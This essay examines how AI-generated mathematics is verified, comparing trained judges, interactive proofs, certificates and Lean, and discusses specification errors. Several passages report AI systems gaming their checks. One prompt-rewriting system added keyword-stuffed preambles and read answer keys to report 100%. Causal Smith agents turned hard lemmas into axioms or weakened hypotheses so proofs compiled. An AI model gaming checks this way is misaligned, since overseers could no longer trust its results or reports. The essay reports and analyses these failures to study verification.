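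As the generator improved, its new proofs became training material for the verifier. The system ran many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If enough analyses with confirmed faults agreed on the lowest score, the proof was given that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, it was labelled 1. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to human experts. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, though they give no figure. The weakness is that if every analysis misses a fault, the proof is labelled 1 and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of fault.

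On the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs with 64 analyses each, and refined them for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six, with partial credit on a fifth, from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Both are gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Unlike AlphaProof, the system did not need people to translate the problems into Lean.

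### Research without formal proof

Contest problems have known solutions. In 2026, informal methods also worked on research questions, usually with experts checking the results. In February, OpenAI attempted all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research-level questions, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such solutions is hard to establish without expert review.

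*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) presents Algorithmist, a system whose reviewers are models. Some of its agents devise algorithms and prove things about them, while others look for gaps, missing cases and unstated assumptions. The system found that a published result about private data analysis was wrong, and it constructed a counterexample with three items. Anyone can check a counterexample that small, so the informal search produced something close to a certificate. Kulkarni is cautious about the proofs. He compares the panels of reviewers to human peer review, which improves reliability without guaranteeing correctness.

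Formal proof can also come after the results have been found and written up. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results in fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography that a model found for roughly $2,000 worth of computation in total. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. This order suits defenders of trained judges, since a system can explore in prose and formally prove only the few results that merit it.

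### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

In a training loop, no expert makes a final check, so the judge's error rate matters much more. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts 95 correct outputs and 90 wrong ones, so about 51% of what it accepts is correct. If only 10 are correct, it accepts nine or ten correct outputs and 99 wrong ones, so about 9% of what it accepts is correct.

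In general, if p is the share of candidates that are correct, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.10(1 − p)).

The table compares this judge with a check that also accepts 95% of correct outputs but only one wrong output in 100,000. (For a perfectly sound checker, every entry would be 100%.)

| Correct among candidates | Correct among accepted, judge that passes 1 wrong output in 10 | Correct among accepted, check that passes 1 wrong output in 100,000 |
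|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 49% |

When the judge accepts an output, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of 9.5. For the stricter check, the factor is 95,000. Both are useful on easy problems. On hard ones, where nearly every candidate is wrong, most of the outputs the judge accepts are still wrong. In Dong and Ma's reported run with the proof assistant Isabelle, 131 of 2.5 million attempts were correct. The judge would have accepted about 124 of those, along with 250,000 wrong proofs. The stricter check would have accepted about 25 wrong ones.

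Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong solution is accepted. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem and submits 50 different wrong solutions. If the verdicts are independent, the judge accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. For the stricter check, the probability is about 0.05%.

Repeated rounds of training might seem to help, because each round filters the outputs again. Assume that each new model produces correct and wrong outputs in the proportions it was trained on. If the judge's mistakes were fresh coin tosses every time, an initial 1% of correct outputs would become 9% after one round, 48% after two and 90% after three. But a judge tends to make the same mistake about the same kind of output. If whatever fooled it once always fools it again, the second round removes nothing and the share stays at 9%. Real judges presumably fall somewhere between these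 extremes. (The error floor of q × β given earlier is much lower for the same numbers, about 10%, because it in effect supposes that training turns every caught error into a correct answer, whereas a filter only discards it.)

A judge with the error rates in the table is much more useful when people make the final decision. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI screening in ordinary language, followed by expert evaluation, on 700 of Erdős's conjectures that a database listed as open. The project counted 13 as addressed: five with apparently new solutions and eight whose solutions were already in the literature. If 13 of 700 attempted solutions were correct, the judge in the table would pass about 12 of them and 69 wrong ones. Most of the solutions it passed would be wrong, but experts would have 81 to read instead of 700. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited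 Expert Review* (2026) presents a judge designed to reduce experts' reading in this way. One step proposes possible errors and another validates them, so that the system rejects more wrong solutions while losing few good ones. Experts confirmed findings it made in mathematical papers and on open conjectures.

### Raising the score without raising correctness

The calculation treats the judge's error rate as fixed, but training pushes the generator towards whatever the judge scores highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

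score = r + B + ε,

where r is the true quality of the output, B is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. Reward hacking, in this definition, means that training raises the average of B while the average of r stays level or falls. The operator sees only the sum.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote an agent's prompt to improve its score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the system changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The score rose although the preamble added nothing. In other runs the system found and read the answer key. These runs reported 100% on all six test suites, where the genuine scores were between 35.3% and 88.9%. Hiding the answers would stop the system from reading them, but it would not prevent the keyword preamble, because the preamble broke no rule.

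People can overfit a judge as well. The same work describes tuning a judge's instructions until the judge agreed exactly with human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset. On the full set of 54 software repositories, it agreed on 51.9%.

In mathematics, the bias is mostly towards leniency. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check individual proof steps and found that weaker verifiers call the vast majority of steps correct. One proof made a general claim but established it only for a single input. Another argued by cases but left out a case. A fairly strong open model accepted both steps, while human annotators caught both errors. Training a generator against that verifier would give it no incentive to cover every case.

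### More judges, newer judges and spot checks

One reply is to combine several weak verifiers and accept only what all of them accept. In theory, five judges with the error rates above would all accept a given wrong output only once in 100,000 times, and would all accept 77% of correct ones, if their mistakes were independent. Apart from the correct outputs they rejected, this would match the right-hand column of the table without any formal proof.

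Independent verdicts are hard to get. Song and colleagues asked the same model for verdicts in three different ways and found that the verdicts correlated only weakly. For a 72-billion-parameter model, requiring all three to agree raised the gap to 3.7 points, from 2.5 for the best single method. For the smallest model, it lowered the gap slightly. So ensembles can help, but one model asked in three ways probably misses many of the same errors each time.

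The 64 checks in DeepSeekMath-V2 have the same limit. If each pass has a one-in-twenty chance of detecting a certain fault, a proof with that fault gets through all 64 about 4% of the time, compared with 95% for a single pass. But if the verifier cannot detect the fault at all, the proof gets through no matter how many passes there are.

Retraining the judge addresses blind spots more directly. DeepSeek's loop does this, and so does WebRL, which retrains its reward model on the current agent's behaviour so that the training data include the tricks now in use. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer screens, describes WebRL along with ProRe, which gathers evidence for the judge's questions from the live environment instead of relying on a log of what the agent did. The survey still lists robustness under sustained optimisation as an open challenge.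 A retrained judge also needs correct labels for the new outputs, and if those come from other judges, errors that all of them miss stay in the data.

Somebody therefore has to check the judge against the truth now and then. These checks can provide evidence that a judge is reliable as well as reveal its errors. In *Heimdall* (2025), a trained verifier marked nearly half of a sample of 8,192 synthetic mathematics problems and solutions as wrong with high confidence. The people who compiled the data had separately found that training on the synthetic problems slightly harmed models, and they planned to remove them.

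Experts can measure a high error rate with a small number of spot checks, but they don't have time to do enough checks to measure a very low one. If they examine 100 randomly chosen wrong outputs and find that the judge rejected them all, they can be 95% confident that its false-acceptance rate is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 wrong outputs, all rejected. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of prose proofs that needed thirty referees for 39 submissions, and the refereeing has to be repeated for every new system. The generator also changes after each round of training, so an old measurement may not hold for the new model.

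### The 722 papers of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), although some of that code does not cover the paper's main theorem. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal version could have issues.

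OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. Within days, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, also counted 14 proofs that had needed repairs. They call such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

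The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean helps. All three go back to one mistake, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error landing at random would more likely than not have hit one of those. The better reason to think Lean would have helped is that its kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign, provided that the formal proof covers the step.

The error rate among the roughly 400 unformalised papers may be 1% or higher, even though only three have been withdrawn, because withdrawals reflect only the errors that somebody has found. Many of the papers are long and specialised, and the mathematician Benjamin Friedman complained in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians had any chance to verify the solutions.

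The release still counts somewhat in favour of informal checking. If the model had written a wrong proof for each of the 3,600 or so problems not in the release, a judge that passed 10% of wrong proofs would have let about 360 through, nearly as many as the problems OpenAI reported on. In mid-November Xena still listed only three retractions. Either OpenAI's filtering was much better than the judge in the table, or the model seldom offered a proof when it didn't have a correct one. The public record doesn't show which, but either would be good news for a system that has to work without formal proofs.

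The two dependent papers are a more worrying sign for self-improvement, because they failed by building on a result from the same release that nobody had properly checked. Other papers have the same structure. Leech and colleagues note that one of them, a proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two further new results from the release, both unconfirmed when they wrote. OpenAI could withdraw the dependent papers because each one states what it relies on. A model trained on the faulty paper would have no such list of what it had learned from it, and the surest way to remove the error would be to retrain the model without that paper.

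## The case for interactive proofs and short certificates

A theorem can establish, without any tests, that a checking algorithm passes fewer than one wrong output in 100,000. Experts cannot realistically show this for a trained judge by spot checks. People who favour interactive proofs and certificates therefore hold that a self-improving system can use any fixed, efficient algorithm with a proven limit on how often it accepts a wrong output, so it does not always need a proof assistant. The algorithm may be a few lines long, and a suitable certificate is often much easier to produce than a proof in Lean.

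### Programs that justify their answers

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) showed how a simple program can check a complicated one by asking it further questions. One example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Suppose a program reports that graphs A and B are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker tosses a coin to pick A or B, shuffles the labels of that graph and asks the program whether the result matches A. A correct program answers yes whenever the coin picked A and no whenever it picked B. If A and B are in fact the same graph, their shuffled copies look exactly alike, so the program's reply cannot depend on the coin and fails the test half the time. The chance that a wrong report passes 20 such tests is below one in a million, whatever the program does.

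Blum and Kannan mostly checked programs without changing them, whereas the certifying algorithms that McConnell and colleagues surveyed produce evidence for their own answers. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes how the software library LEDA came to adopt this design. In 1991 its developers added a program that decides whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines. Two years later a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared impossible to draw without crossings, together with such a drawing. They needed some days to find the bug. The program now justifies both answers by returning a drawing if there is one and otherwise identifying one of two small patterns inside the graph that cannot be drawn without a crossing. One of these patterns is five points all joined to one another.

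To trust a negative answer, a user needs to know only that these two patterns are impossible to draw. In 1930 Kuratowski proved a much harder theorem, that every undrawable graph contains one of them. His theorem guarantees completeness, meaning that every correct negative answer can be proved this way, but the check is sound even for a user who has never heard of it.

Short checkers can still be wrong. Another LEDA program pairs up as many points of a graph as possible and proves that no larger set of pairs exists. A published version of its checker never tested whether the same point appeared in two pairs, which is not allowed. Alkassar and colleagues rewrote the checker in C and proved it correct by machine, which was feasible because the checker was so small.

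Verifying only a small checker can save much work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, by Namjoshi and Zuck, compares two treatments of a standard step in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. One team proved a 1,000-line implementation correct for all inputs, which took about 10,000 lines of proof script and more than a person-year of expert effort. Another team made the step produce a certificate on each run, which took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. The second method guarantees only the runs that have been checked, but that is enough for a system that filters its own outputs.

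When the output is a program that will run many times, one certificate can cover all its runs. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a computer that receives a program from an untrusted source and has a published safety policy, which might forbid the program to touch memory that isn't its own. The sender attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. This proves less than full correctness, because a safe program can still compute the wrong answer. In return, the trusted base can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes one of under 2,700 lines, while Java virtual machines, which also screen untrusted programs, needed 50,000 to 200,000.

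### Verifiers, soundness error and verifiability

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, bring these ideas to learned models. They start from the interactive proof, a notion from the 1980s in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier. The verifier, V, is a checker that may toss coins and ask questions. Given an input x and a claimed output y, it sends the prover a query, receives a reply, and continues for a fixed number of rounds before it accepts or rejects. It has to satisfy interactive versions of completeness and soundness:

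- Completeness: there is an honest prover that, for every input x, makes V accept the correct output with certainty.
- Soundness: for every input x, every wrong output y and every prover, V accepts with probability at most s.

The number s is the soundness error. V must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power and access to V's code.

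Verifiability is a property of the model. It is the probability that V accepts when somebody draws an input x from a given distribution μ and the model supplies both the output and the replies. A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β. (In the error-floor formula q × β, the same letter stood for the share of wrong outputs that a check accepts, which is closer to s here.)

A model that often convinces a sound verifier must often be right. Every accepted output is either correct or wrong, so

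β ≤ Pr[accepted] = Pr[accepted and correct] + Pr[accepted and wrong] ≤ Pr[correct] + s.

The last step holds because "accepted and correct" cannot be more probable than "correct", and because V accepts any wrong output with probability at most s. Subtracting s from both ends shows that the model is correct with probability at least β − s. For example, if V accepts 96% of a model's outputs and s is 1%, we can conclude without an answer key that the model is right at least 95% of the time.

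In a training loop, the share of wrong outputs among the accepted ones matters more, and by the same reasoning it is at most s/β. If V accepts only one output in 1,000, a soundness error of 1% is no guarantee, since all the accepted outputs could be wrong. A soundness error of one in a billion would keep the wrong share to at most one in a million.

Repetition can reduce the soundness error to such figures. If V runs k times with fresh coin tosses and accepts only when every run accepts, the error falls from s to sᵏ. With s = ½, thirty runs bring it below one in a billion. This works because the chance of error comes from V's coin tosses, and the bound of s applies to each run separately, whichever wrong output the prover is defending. The 64 checks in DeepSeekMath-V2 have no such guarantee, since they can all miss the same fault.

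Soundness therefore covers every input, including those chosen to cause trouble, while verifiability is an average over μ. A model with a verifiability of 96% may fail on every input of some rare kind. If the problems change, as they do when a system writes its own, verifiability can fall to zero without any change in s. The system then gets fewer training examples, but if s is zero, the ones it gets are still correct.

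### The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159

Amit and colleagues chose a task with a very short certificate. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. For 212 and 159 it is 53, and the certificate is the pair of whole numbers 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

1. 53 divides both numbers: 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
2. The certificate produces 53: 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

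The first check shows that 53 is a common divisor of 212 and 159. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both also divides their difference, 53, so it cannot exceed 53.

Each check stops a different kind of wrong answer. The answer 1 passes the first check, since 1 divides everything. To pass the second, the prover would need whole numbers u and v with 212u + 159v = 1. But 212u and 159v are both multiples of 53, so their sum is too, and no such u and v exist. The answer 106 passes the second check with the certificate 2 and −2, because 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 = 106. It fails the first, because 159 divided by 106 leaves a remainder of 53. (The verifier must also insist on a positive answer. Otherwise −53 would pass both checks with −1 and 1.)

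The soundness error is zero, and the verifier needs only two multiplications, one addition and two divisions. This is an interactive proof that consists of a single message from the prover. A suitable pair always exists, and the extended Euclidean algorithm finds it.

### Training a model to produce the certificate

A model that gives the right answer does not automatically know how to prove it. Amit and colleagues propose two training methods.

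Transcript learning needs conversations in which V accepted. The model learns to reproduce the output and the prover's replies one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. Matching a whole accepted transcript guarantees acceptance, so the probability of a match is a lower bound on verifiability, and each training step raises this bound on average. Under simplifying assumptions, Amit and colleagues prove that the method reaches a verifiability of 1 − ε with a number of examples proportional to C²/ε², where C is the number of tokens the prover sends, so a certificate twice as long needs four times as many examples under this bound. One of the assumptions, that the probability of a match is a concave function of the model's parameters, does not hold for neural networks in general.

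An honest prover can produce the transcripts if it runs fast enough. Otherwise it may be possible to choose part of the proof first and build the problem from it. For example, Pratt's certificate for a prime p requires the prime factors of p − 1, which are hard to find for large p. Somebody who chooses the factors first can multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. After a few attempts, they will probably have a prime and the hard part of its certificate. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill.

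Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback needs no ready-made transcripts. The model writes an output and replies to V's queries. If V accepts, training makes the whole conversation more likely, and otherwise the model is left unchanged. This is close to expert iteration and has the same weakness at the start, because a model whose proofs V never accepts gets no training signal. Amit and colleagues therefore begin with transcript learning, then switch to verifier feedback.

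They tested the methods on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters, trained from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The table shows how often each version gave the right divisor on 1,000 new pairs, and how often it also supplied a valid certificate.

| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer with valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
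| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

For more than 38% of the pairs, the model trained with plain transcript learning gave the correct answer but could not prove it. A loop that used this check would lose all those good examples and admit no bad ones. Verifier feedback helped but was extremely slow. Roughly doubling verifiability took four million training steps and more than a month on one GPU, starting from a weaker model than the one in the table's second row.

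Training on annotated transcripts was much faster, with runs of about 75 minutes. These transcripts include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm before the certificate. For 46 and 39, the algorithm produces the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1, and the certificate is −11 and 13, since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. The verifier does not receive the intermediate steps, so they cannot weaken soundness. The model also learned to do more than carry out the steps it was shown. When the annotations stopped after a fixed number of steps, it still proved more answers than Euclid's algorithm could have completed in that number of steps.

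The experiment shows that a network can learn to give answers and prove them correct. But Euclid's algorithm already solves this task perfectly and instantly, so the results provide little evidence about problems for which people would want a learned model.

### Certificates for best plans and impossible formulas

Many practical problems have certificates of the same kind. A linear program asks for the largest value of some total under limits that are also simple sums. For example, maximise 3x + 2y when x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, and neither x nor y is negative. The plan x = 3, y = 1 meets the limits and gives 11. To prove that no plan does better, the prover supplies one multiplier for each of the first two limits, in this case 2 and 1. The checker confirms that the multipliers are not negative, multiplies each limit by its own and adds the results:

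2(x + y) + 1·x ≤ 2·4 + 1·3, or 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The multipliers are called a dual solution. Whenever a linear program has a best value, some dual solution proves that value is optimal, so this checker is complete as well as sound, provided it does exact arithmetic. In lecture slides on certifying algorithms, Kurt Mehlhorn, a co-author of McConnell's survey, lists duality among the general techniques.

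If x and y must be whole numbers, the multipliers may prove only a weaker limit, and no short certificate is known for the general case. The same asymmetry appears with Boolean formulas, which combine variables that can be true or false. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that make the whole formula true. Any values it finds are a short certificate that anyone can test, but if none exist, the certificate has to rule out every combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added variable.

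Solvers use deduction to show that a set of conditions, called clauses, cannot all be true. Given "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b", and "not a or not b", a solver can derive a from the first two and "not a" from the other two. The resulting contradiction is called the empty clause. *Happy Ending* (2024), which settles a geometry problem this way, describes the usual certificate as a list of clauses to add and delete that must include the empty clause. A separate checker confirms each addition, so nobody has to trust the solver.

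A certificate that a solution exists can be far smaller than a certificate that none exists. One example is Schur's problem with five colours, which is to find the largest n for which one can colour the numbers from 1 to n without giving a, b and a + b all the same colour. The answer is 160. A list of 160 colours proves that 160 is possible. The proof in *Schur Number Five* (2017) that 161 is impossible takes up more than two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. A formally verified checker took about 36 years of processor time to check it, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019).

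Checking a proof can take more computation than finding it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports on a proof about colouring Pythagorean triples, sets of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with 3² + 4² = 5². The solver needed 508 days of processor time and produced a 175-terabyte proof. Converting the proof into a form that a verified checker could handle took another 871 days and more than doubled its size, and the check took 2,608 days. Better formats have since made checking less demanding. In *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026), a verified checker needed less time and memory than one of the solvers whose proofs it confirmed.

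People still sometimes do without certificates because of their size. *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026) covers how many points can be placed in a small cubic grid with no three in a line. For one grid size, the upper limit relies on a single solver in the hardest cases, because the certificates run to tens of gigabytes and are not kept. *An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3,3,3,3)* (2026) relies on 296,081 formulas having no solution. Two different solvers agreed on every formula, but the Lean proof assumes their results without checking them. Agreement between two solvers is good evidence but, like a vote between two judges, it has no proven soundness bound.

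### What interaction adds, and what it costs the prover

An interactive proof can show that a formula has no solution without sending an enormous file. The method is to count solutions. Take the formula "a or b", which is true for three of the four combinations of values. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

g(a, b) = a + b − ab

is then 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding it up over the four combinations gives the number of solutions. The prover claims that this number is 3, and the verifier wants to confirm it without adding up all the terms. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only remainders on division by 101 count.

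1. The prover adds up the two values of b but leaves a open, and sends the result, p(a) = g(a, 0) + g(a, 1) = a + 1. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and asks for a justification of p(5) = 6. The prover sends r(b) = g(5, b) = 5 − 4b, and the verifier checks that r(0) + r(1) = 6.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and works out g(5, 7) for itself. It gets −23, which agrees with r(7).

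A prover that falsely claims four solutions has to send a different expression at the first step, such as 2a + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so they differ at the random number with probability at least 100/101. The prover must then defend p(5) = 11 when the true value is 6, and the next round works the same way. The verifier calculates the final value itself, so it accepts the false claim with probability at most 2/101. A large enough modulus makes this probability as small as required.

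With n variables, the verifier needs only n rounds, and it can check a claim of zero solutions in the same way as any other. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this kind of protocol to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026), a lecture by one of Amit's co-authors, presents this as covering any problem one could dream of solving.

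The difficulty is that the honest prover in the protocol above has to add up 2ⁿ terms. The obvious formula for Schur's problem has 161 × 5 = 805 variables, and no computer will ever add up 2⁸⁰⁵ terms one by one. The SAT solver avoided that sum by deduction, which is why its two-petabyte certificate exists. Soundness can hold even if no prover is able to convince the verifier, and in that case a self-improving system would learn nothing.

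Researchers have therefore looked for doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover also runs in polynomial time. These exist for broad classes of problems, including those that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. *iSMC* (2026) presents a working tool with interactive certification for model checking, the exhaustive analysis of how a system can behave, so at least one polynomial-memory problem has a usable prover. Other methods shrink the certificate. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, showed how to rewrite a proof so that a checker can read a tiny random part of it and still catch errors with high probability. The short cryptographic proofs now in common use, called SNARKs, build on this work, but they are sound only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. The trusted base must then include the assumption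 that the prover cannot do so, which is harder to rely on if the prover keeps getting more capable.

### Large models, and questions that need a person

Each verifier so far works for only one task. The one for common divisors cannot check sorting, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for their single task. Paradise lists as an open problem whether one model could read the description of any verifier in some class and produce proofs for it.

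Developers of large models have adopted the training method more readily than the guarantee. The language model Tülu 3 (November 2024) was trained with a version of verifier feedback called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and the method then spread to medicine, robotics and other fields. But the verifiers have, in Paradise's words, "rarely been provably sound", and many only compare the final answer with a key. The large systems with a sound verifier are mostly theorem provers. Amit and colleagues point out that a model writing Lean proofs fits their definition of a self-proving model, with a proof of one message and Lean as the verifier. So the best evidence that self-proving models work at scale comes from systems that use proof assistants, which this approach was meant to do without.

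Some researchers keep the conversation but replace the fixed verifier with a language model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one model question another. The formal guarantees do not automatically hold for such a verifier, so the paper's stated aim is only to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in experiments. Training the prover and verifier against each other does not by itself restore the guarantees. Paradise summarises the theory for a simple version of this game. If the verifier commits to its strategy first, it is sound and complete in any stable outcome. If the prover commits first, or both choose at once, an outcome can be stable even when the verifier is not sound and complete. This favours fixing the verifier before training starts.

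A fixed verifier could still consult people. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations that use an "oracle", a source of answers such as human judgement or the web that the verifier can query but not look inside. Shamir's result does not extend to such computations, and an earlier theorem shows that no interactive proof can handle all of them efficiently. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every one. Earlier work dealt with oracles by having two models debate, which assumes that they are equally able and that one of them is honest.

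The protocol by Chen and colleagues needs only one prover when the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The number of questions to the oracle is then roughly proportional to 1/ε. For example, a verdict on a long document might depend on 10,000 human judgements and stay the same unless more than 1% of them change. To reverse the verdict, a prover must falsify more than 100 judgements, and a person who checks 500 at random would miss all the false ones less than 0.7% of the time. The rest of the protocol proves that the prover combined the judgements correctly.

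They give a legal contract as an example of a text too long for people to check in full, but a contract may be a poor fit because one bad clause can ruin it. They suggest adding robustness by asking several people and taking the majority. For a contract of 1,000 clauses, that wouldn't save any work. Changing about one in 2,000 of all the answers is enough to reverse the majority on one clause, so the verifier would need to ask on the order of 2,000 questions. Asking about each clause once would take only 1,000.

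## The case that proof moves the judgement into the specification

A person who checks 500 answers for an interactive verifier is exercising judgement. Sceptics about proof argue that people exercise judgement in every other case too, but earlier, when they decide whether a formal statement matches what people meant. A proof assistant or certificate checker then compares the output with that statement. If one system writes both the statement and the proof, it can pass the check by proving the wrong statement.

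This objection grants that the checker is sound. A sound checker reduces Rajput and colleagues' error floor, q × β, to zero if β is the rate at which the checker accepts outputs that violate the *formal* statement. If β also covers outputs that violate the intention behind the statement, it includes every provable mistranslation.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with a zero in it

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, gives an example that fits on one line of Lean:

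∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false, though it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, so the statement needs the condition that a, b and c are greater than 0.

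Lean accepts the line because a statement can be well formed without being true. No proof of it will pass the kernel, so if the statement is only a goal, the mistake wastes computing time but lets nothing false through.

The same line does more harm when a system disproves it or uses it as an assumption. A system that also looks for disproofs, as AlphaProof does, would disprove it at once, and if it records the result as "Fermat's Last Theorem is false", it has learned a falsehood. Anything follows from a false assumption, so every theorem that assumes the line has a valid proof, even "if this statement holds, then 1 = 2".

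### A search program that never searches

In programming, a similar slip can make a useless program pass. Suppose somebody wants a program that finds a number in a sorted list, and writes this specification:

- Precondition: the list is not empty, and for all positions i and j, the item at i is less than the item at j.
- Postcondition: if the program returns a position, the number is there. If it answers "not found", the number is not in the list.

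The precondition is missing the words "whenever i comes before j". Without them, i and j can be the same position, and no item is less than itself. No list meets the precondition, so the program has no legal input on which it could violate the postcondition. Even a program that always answers "not found" can be validly proved correct. Logicians call a statement vacuous when it holds only because it applies to nothing.

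Vacuity also occurs in mathematics. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum that an AI system could make a worthless proof look believable by putting inconsistent variables before the theorem, though he added that such tricks had been rare up to then. *Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes another form, in which a definition expands to "true", so every object satisfies it. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and it warns about the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. It doesn't warn about trivial definitions, so somebody has to read the statement.

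### A system that writes both sides

Causal Smith is the kind of self-improving system the sceptics have in mind. It works on causal inference, the study of what would happen if somebody intervened, for example by giving a patient a drug. Its agents propose a result in ordinary language, write a Lean version, prove it and write the paper. The system also adds reusable lemmas to its library, and later runs build on them.

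Tan and Syrgkanis report two failures from their own runs. In one, an agent turned the hard lemmas into axioms, so the code compiled without proofs of them. In the other, a model altered a hypothesis, which made the Lean theorem weaker than the one in the paper. A list of axioms would expose the first failure but not the second, because the Lean proof was a correct proof of the weaker theorem.

Filtering by proof can make such mistakes more common among the accepted outputs than among the candidates. Suppose a system translates 1,000 hard conjectures into Lean and gets 900 right. It proves 5% of these faithful statements, which is 45. The other 100 translations are too weak, and it proves 90 of them because weak statements tend to be easy. All 135 proofs are valid, but two thirds of them prove something other than the conjecture. If the conjectures are harder, so that the system proves only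 0.5% of the faithful statements but still proves 90 of the weak ones, that share rises to about 95%. A trained judge has the same problem with hard problems, except that the mistakes come from the judge instead of the translator.

### What the Lean code of 2026 states

When a paper comes with Lean code, Buzzard first asks whether the code's main statement matches the paper's. In November 2026 he asked this of the mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before. Of the 290 results with Lean code, around 38 (about 13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

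OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the papers before some formalisations were finished. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who sees "with Lean code" beside the title could easily assume the whole conjecture was machine-checked. A training pipeline that labels papers by whether their code compiles would mislabel 38 papers in the same way.

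The same question arises with OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the six accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but the Lean theorem doesn't establish the broader results.

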